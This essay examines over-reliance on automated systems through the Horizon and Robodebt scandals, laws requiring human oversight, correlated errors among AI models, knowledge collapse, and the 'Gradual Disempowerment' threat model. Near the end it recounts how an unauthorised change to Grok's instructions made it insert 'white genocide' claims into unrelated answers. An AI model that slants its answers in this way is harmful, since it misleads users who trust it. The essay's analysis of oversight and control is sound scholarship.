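Some of the money recorded as missing had never existed. At a branch in the Scottish village of Dalmellington, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was confirming the arrival of £8,000 in cash. Each further press of the key recorded another £8,000, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

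A system can be right nearly all the time and still be wrong about most of the people it incriminates. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts each month, the software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 1,000, and one subpostmaster in 2,000 steals. The software is right about 99.9% of the accounts, but each month it shows ten false shortfalls and five real ones, so two-thirds of the subpostmasters with a shortfall are innocent. An investigator who thinks a shortfall is almost certainly real because the software is so reliable has confused its accuracy on all accounts with its accuracy on those showing a shortfall.

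The Post Office shifted the burden of proof to the subpostmaster by treating Horizon's figure as a debt and expecting her to explain it. In court, the prosecution still had to prove theft or false accounting, but the law presumed that the computer had worked properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to find that evidence without access to the system. The Post Office could get such evidence through Fujitsu, but did not disclose the faults it knew about.

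Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer printout was inadmissible unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this section. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have instead presumed that the computer was working properly. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was not.

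Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* adds that the Post Office had argued for this change and began prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in the year the change took effect. It also cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who blames the change on the mistaken beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them. The subpostmaster in Dalmellington did press the key too often, but the screen did not show what each press had done.

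People disagree about how much the presumption mattered. The UK government attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. According to Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024), prosecutors apparently never invoked the presumption in the Horizon cases, though it affected them anyway. These explanations are compatible, because prosecutors who could presume that Horizon worked had little reason to look for its faults. They would have had to look if they had needed to show that it worked.

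About 550 subpostmasters eventually sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was not "remotely robust", and found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Courts then began to overturn convictions, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024.

This was far too late for many people. Seema Misra went to prison in 2010 on her son's tenth birthday, when she was eight weeks pregnant, Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions to the Victims and Courts*). Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports his finding that more than 13 people may have killed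 themselves because of the scandal.

The Post Office Project reports that Sir Wyn was also satisfied that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Justice Gap quotes his report as saying that the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

### Whether courts still presume that computers work

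As of October 2026, the presumption remains part of English law. In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Under the amendment, if someone had reasonable grounds to challenge computer evidence, the court could admit it only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

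Those rules have not yet done so. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on hearsay evidence from computers, but the next set of amendments, most of which came into force on 5 October, left the part on hearsay unchanged. The rules may not be able to abolish the presumption. The committee agreed at its June meeting that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that, and the presumption is also part of the common law.

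There is a practical case for some such presumption. Computer evidence is now part of most serious fraud cases and huge numbers of driving cases, and without one a motorist could delay his trial by demanding proof that every device had worked. The Ministry of Justice therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or a plagiarism detector's findings. The reform would not cover breathalyser readings, photographs or text messages. On the worry about delay, Lord Arbuthnot pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function.

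American judges have also hesitated. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed that a machine's output offered without an expert witness should have to pass the same reliability test as an expert's testimony. In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the committee decided to study the proposal further.

Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how an accused person could contest a computer's evidence without proper access to the system. Such access is probably more important than the wording of the presumption. If defendants could obtain a system's error records and pay an expert to examine them, the formal burden of proof would matter less. Without the records, a defendant may have no evidence to offer, even to a sympathetic judge.

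Access to evidence may soon depend partly on software. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* reports that police in England and Wales will use AI to sort through evidence they may have to disclose, which in some fraud cases runs to more than four million documents. This could help defendants, since nobody can read that many. But a defendant who wants to challenge one computer's output might then have to rely on another computer to find the relevant file.

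### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to identify people who were overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually covered much longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the total income evenly across the fortnights in that period and treated the average as what the person had actually earned in each one.

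For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claim benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaged over the year, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight. If she had correctly reported no income while claiming, the scheme would treat her as having concealed A$1,000 a fortnight. The tax office's figure for her annual income could be right, but her benefits depended on her income in each fortnight.

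Officials had often checked a discrepancy with the employer before claiming that someone owed money. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain it instead. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the department used the average and sent her a bill. This moved the burden of proof to her, because the government was claiming a debt it had not shown to exist.

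When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that. In July 2023 a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission had heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

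The Commission found that government lawyers had advised the department in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was not a lawful basis for raising debts. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled several times that averages could not prove a debt. An appeal might have led to a public ruling against the department, but it did not appeal and went on using averages for everyone else. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

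Both institutions handled complaints one at a time, so nobody who complained could see the pattern. Many subpostmasters recalled the Post Office's helpline telling them that no one else was having problems. A person who won her case against Robodebt escaped her own debt, but the next person to receive a bill was not told about her win.

### The right to a human decision

European law tries to prevent such cases partly by requiring human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person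 can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

The "solely" in Article 22 leaves a large gap. The article would probably not have protected the subpostmasters, because auditors, prosecutors and juries all took part in the decisions against them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. A bank therefore cannot always avoid the rule by having an employee approve a result that the score has in effect determined.

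Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the danger of over-reliance, which the Act calls automation bias.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

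The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether to reclaim benefits, but its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people have written. Robodebt's method of dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule, so a government could use it again and probably not have to provide the oversight that Article 14 requires.

### Whether human reviewers can do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies ask. Reviewers often follow wrong recommendations, as in the experiments on over-reliance, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, people who predicted defendants' behaviour with the help of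 a risk score were less accurate than the score alone, and could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the score's.

Green thinks such policies can do harm because they reassure the public about algorithms that governments should not be using. They also make it easy to blame the official who approved a bad decision instead of the agency that bought the software. He proposes that an agency must justify using an algorithm at all, and show by experiment that any human oversight it relies on works. The public or its representatives would then decide whether to approve the plan.

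Some evidence points the other way. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers at an American child-welfare hotline who decided which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to display some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They also had their own information, such as what the caller had told them.

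This may explain why oversight works in some places and not in others. A hotline worker who has just heard that a child has a broken arm has a reason to doubt a low score, while a reviewer who sees only the score can do little except trust it or guess. Robodebt's officials could have got independent information by asking employers for payslips, but the scheme saved money by skipping that step.

Johann Laux accepts that reviewers are unreliable, but argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that institutions can plan for this, as democracies do with politicians. Institutions can limit reviewers' terms of office, have several people decide together, require reasons and let courts examine the result. These measures seem compatible with Green's proposal. They would have helped Robodebt's victims more than an extra official approving each letter,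 who would have looked at the same average.

### A hundred and one judges

So far the harm has come from institutions that used a source against people. A different risk arises when everyone willingly follows the same source because it is usually right.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically why a group can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all 101 instead copy a source that is right 95% of the time, the majority will be right only 95% of the time, although every member has become much more reliable.

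Mistakes would also be harder to notice among people who copy a source, because all 101 would agree on the wrong answer. When a majority of independent judges is wrong, nearly half the group usually still supports the right answer, and someone might listen to them.

Copying by a few members does no harm. If some of the group copy the source and the rest judge independently, the results are approximately:

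| People who copy the source | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 20 | 97% |
| 30 | 95% |
| 101 | 95% |

When ten people follow the source, the group benefits from its better judgment without giving it control of the outcome. When thirty follow it, its answer nearly always decides the vote, and the other 71 people rarely affect the result.

The 98% figure depends on independence, meaning that one person's mistake does not make anyone else's more likely. Real groups are never fully independent, because people read the same newspapers, learn from the same textbooks and talk to one another, and some misleading evidence would fool almost anybody. If all 101 people always made the same mistakes, their majority would be right only 60% of the time, and copying the source would be a great improvement. A real group falls somewhere in between, so a 95% source might well do better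 than its majority. A source that was right 99% of the time would do better than even a fully independent group.

What people are deciding also matters. If each of the 101 is choosing her own pension, the outcome doesn't depend on a majority. Copying the source reduces the average number who choose badly from about 40 to about 5, but one time in twenty, everybody chooses badly at once. A society can support 40 people who each lost money for a different reason more easily than a whole generation that bought the same worthless fund.

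Kleinberg and Raghavan found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that companies can make worse hiring decisions overall if they all rank applicants with the same algorithm, even when the algorithm is more accurate than any of them would be alone. Using several AI models instead of one may not make decisions much more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two wrong answers would match by chance a third of the time.

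A few people might keep judging independently to catch the source's mistakes. If ten people are each right 60% of the time, about four will disagree with the source when it is right and about six when it is wrong, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of a mistake. If they are right 90% of the time, those numbers become about one and nine. A small group of checkers can therefore be useful only if its members judge well, and people who have worked with the source for years may lose that skill.

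### Knowledge collapse

A widely used source can also change what knowledge is available to anyone. Andrew Peterson, in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), argues that language models tend to produce common answers and leave out rare ones. If these answers are so easy to get that people stop looking elsewhere, unusual ideas may gradually disappear from public knowledge, even though nobody has refuted them.

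Peterson tested this with a simulation in which people learned either by traditional methods or from a cheaper AI source that omitted rare information. When the AI source was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when it had no price advantage. That number depends on the model's assumptions, including how much the AI source leaves out. Peterson notes that people can seek out rare knowledge if they realise it is valuable, which might prevent the collapse.

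Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe how AI advice could reduce what a society knows even if the advice was excellent. In their model, people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. Good AI advice makes this effort unnecessary for each person, so fewer people make it, and shared knowledge shrinks. Beyond a certain point, more accurate advice can leave society worse off. The model would be too pessimistic if AI systems produced enough new knowledge to replace what people stopped contributing.

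Something like this may already have happened among programmers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public, fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was less available. A programmer who asks a chatbot may get her answer faster, but other programmers can't read it. Some of the questions that people stopped posting had probably been answered on the site many times already, so the fall in activity may overstate the loss of knowledge.

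Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of answers directly in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, putting questions on 155 topics to 27 models. Nearly all the models made a narrower range of claims than a basic web search returned. But newer models tended to make more varied claims than older ones, and letting a model look things up also increased the variety. The study did not measure whether the claims were true, and a narrower range is no loss if the missing claims were false. Overall, this evidence makes a loss of variety plausible but does not show that public knowledge is collapsing.

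### Gradual disempowerment

Bentham's Bulldog proposed that people deliberately hand most major decisions to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of those decisions without choosing to give it up, and without any AI system trying to take it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even where they have no vote, since they can strike or refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them.

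Each step could be sensible on its own. A company that kept human managers might lose business to one that did not, and a ministry that ignored an AI system's advice might govern worse. The paper also argues that losses in one area would spread to others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence governments, and governments that taxed those companies would need citizens less. People might understand what was happening and still be unable to stop it.

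One objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote and own property, and politicians court them. Norway gets a lot of money from oil and remains democratic. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and many other governments that live on oil revenue pay little attention to their citizens. Workers also have a reason to protect pensioners, because they expect to grow old themselves. These examples suggest that laws and voting rights can protect people whom the economy no longer needs, but not that they always will.

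Another objection is that AI could help people defend their interests. If everyone had a capable and loyal adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. This is a serious objection, because the argument assumes that people will fail to coordinate, and better advice might help them succeed. But it depends on the adviser being loyal to its user rather than to the company that runs it. Even a loyal adviser might correctly advise each manager to replace her staff before her competitors replace theirs.

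The paper describes a possible future and gives no measurements showing that it has begun. But its argument does not depend on AI systems making mistakes, so greater accuracy would not weaken it and might speed up the process it describes.

### Who controls a source that everyone follows

Someone who can change a source that everyone follows can affect what everyone does without having any authority over them. In May 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the answers had nothing to do with their questions. A change that made every answer about pensions slightly more favourable to one company's funds would have been much harder to notice.

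Publishing a system's instructions and letting outsiders test it would make such changes easier to detect. Competition would also help, if rival systems had different owners and made different mistakes. These safeguards would still rely on people who can recognise a bad answer. Danaher's worry about opaque government by algorithm also applies, since citizens who cannot follow how a system reaches its answers may be unable to tell when someone has tampered with it.

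The same problem would remain even if the source were infallible. People who knew it could not be wrong would have no reason to keep checking its answers, and if someone later replaced it with an imitation, they might have no way of finding out. The subpostmasters at least knew they had not taken any money, whereas someone who has always relied on an automated adviser to choose her pension has no comparable knowledge that would let her contradict it.
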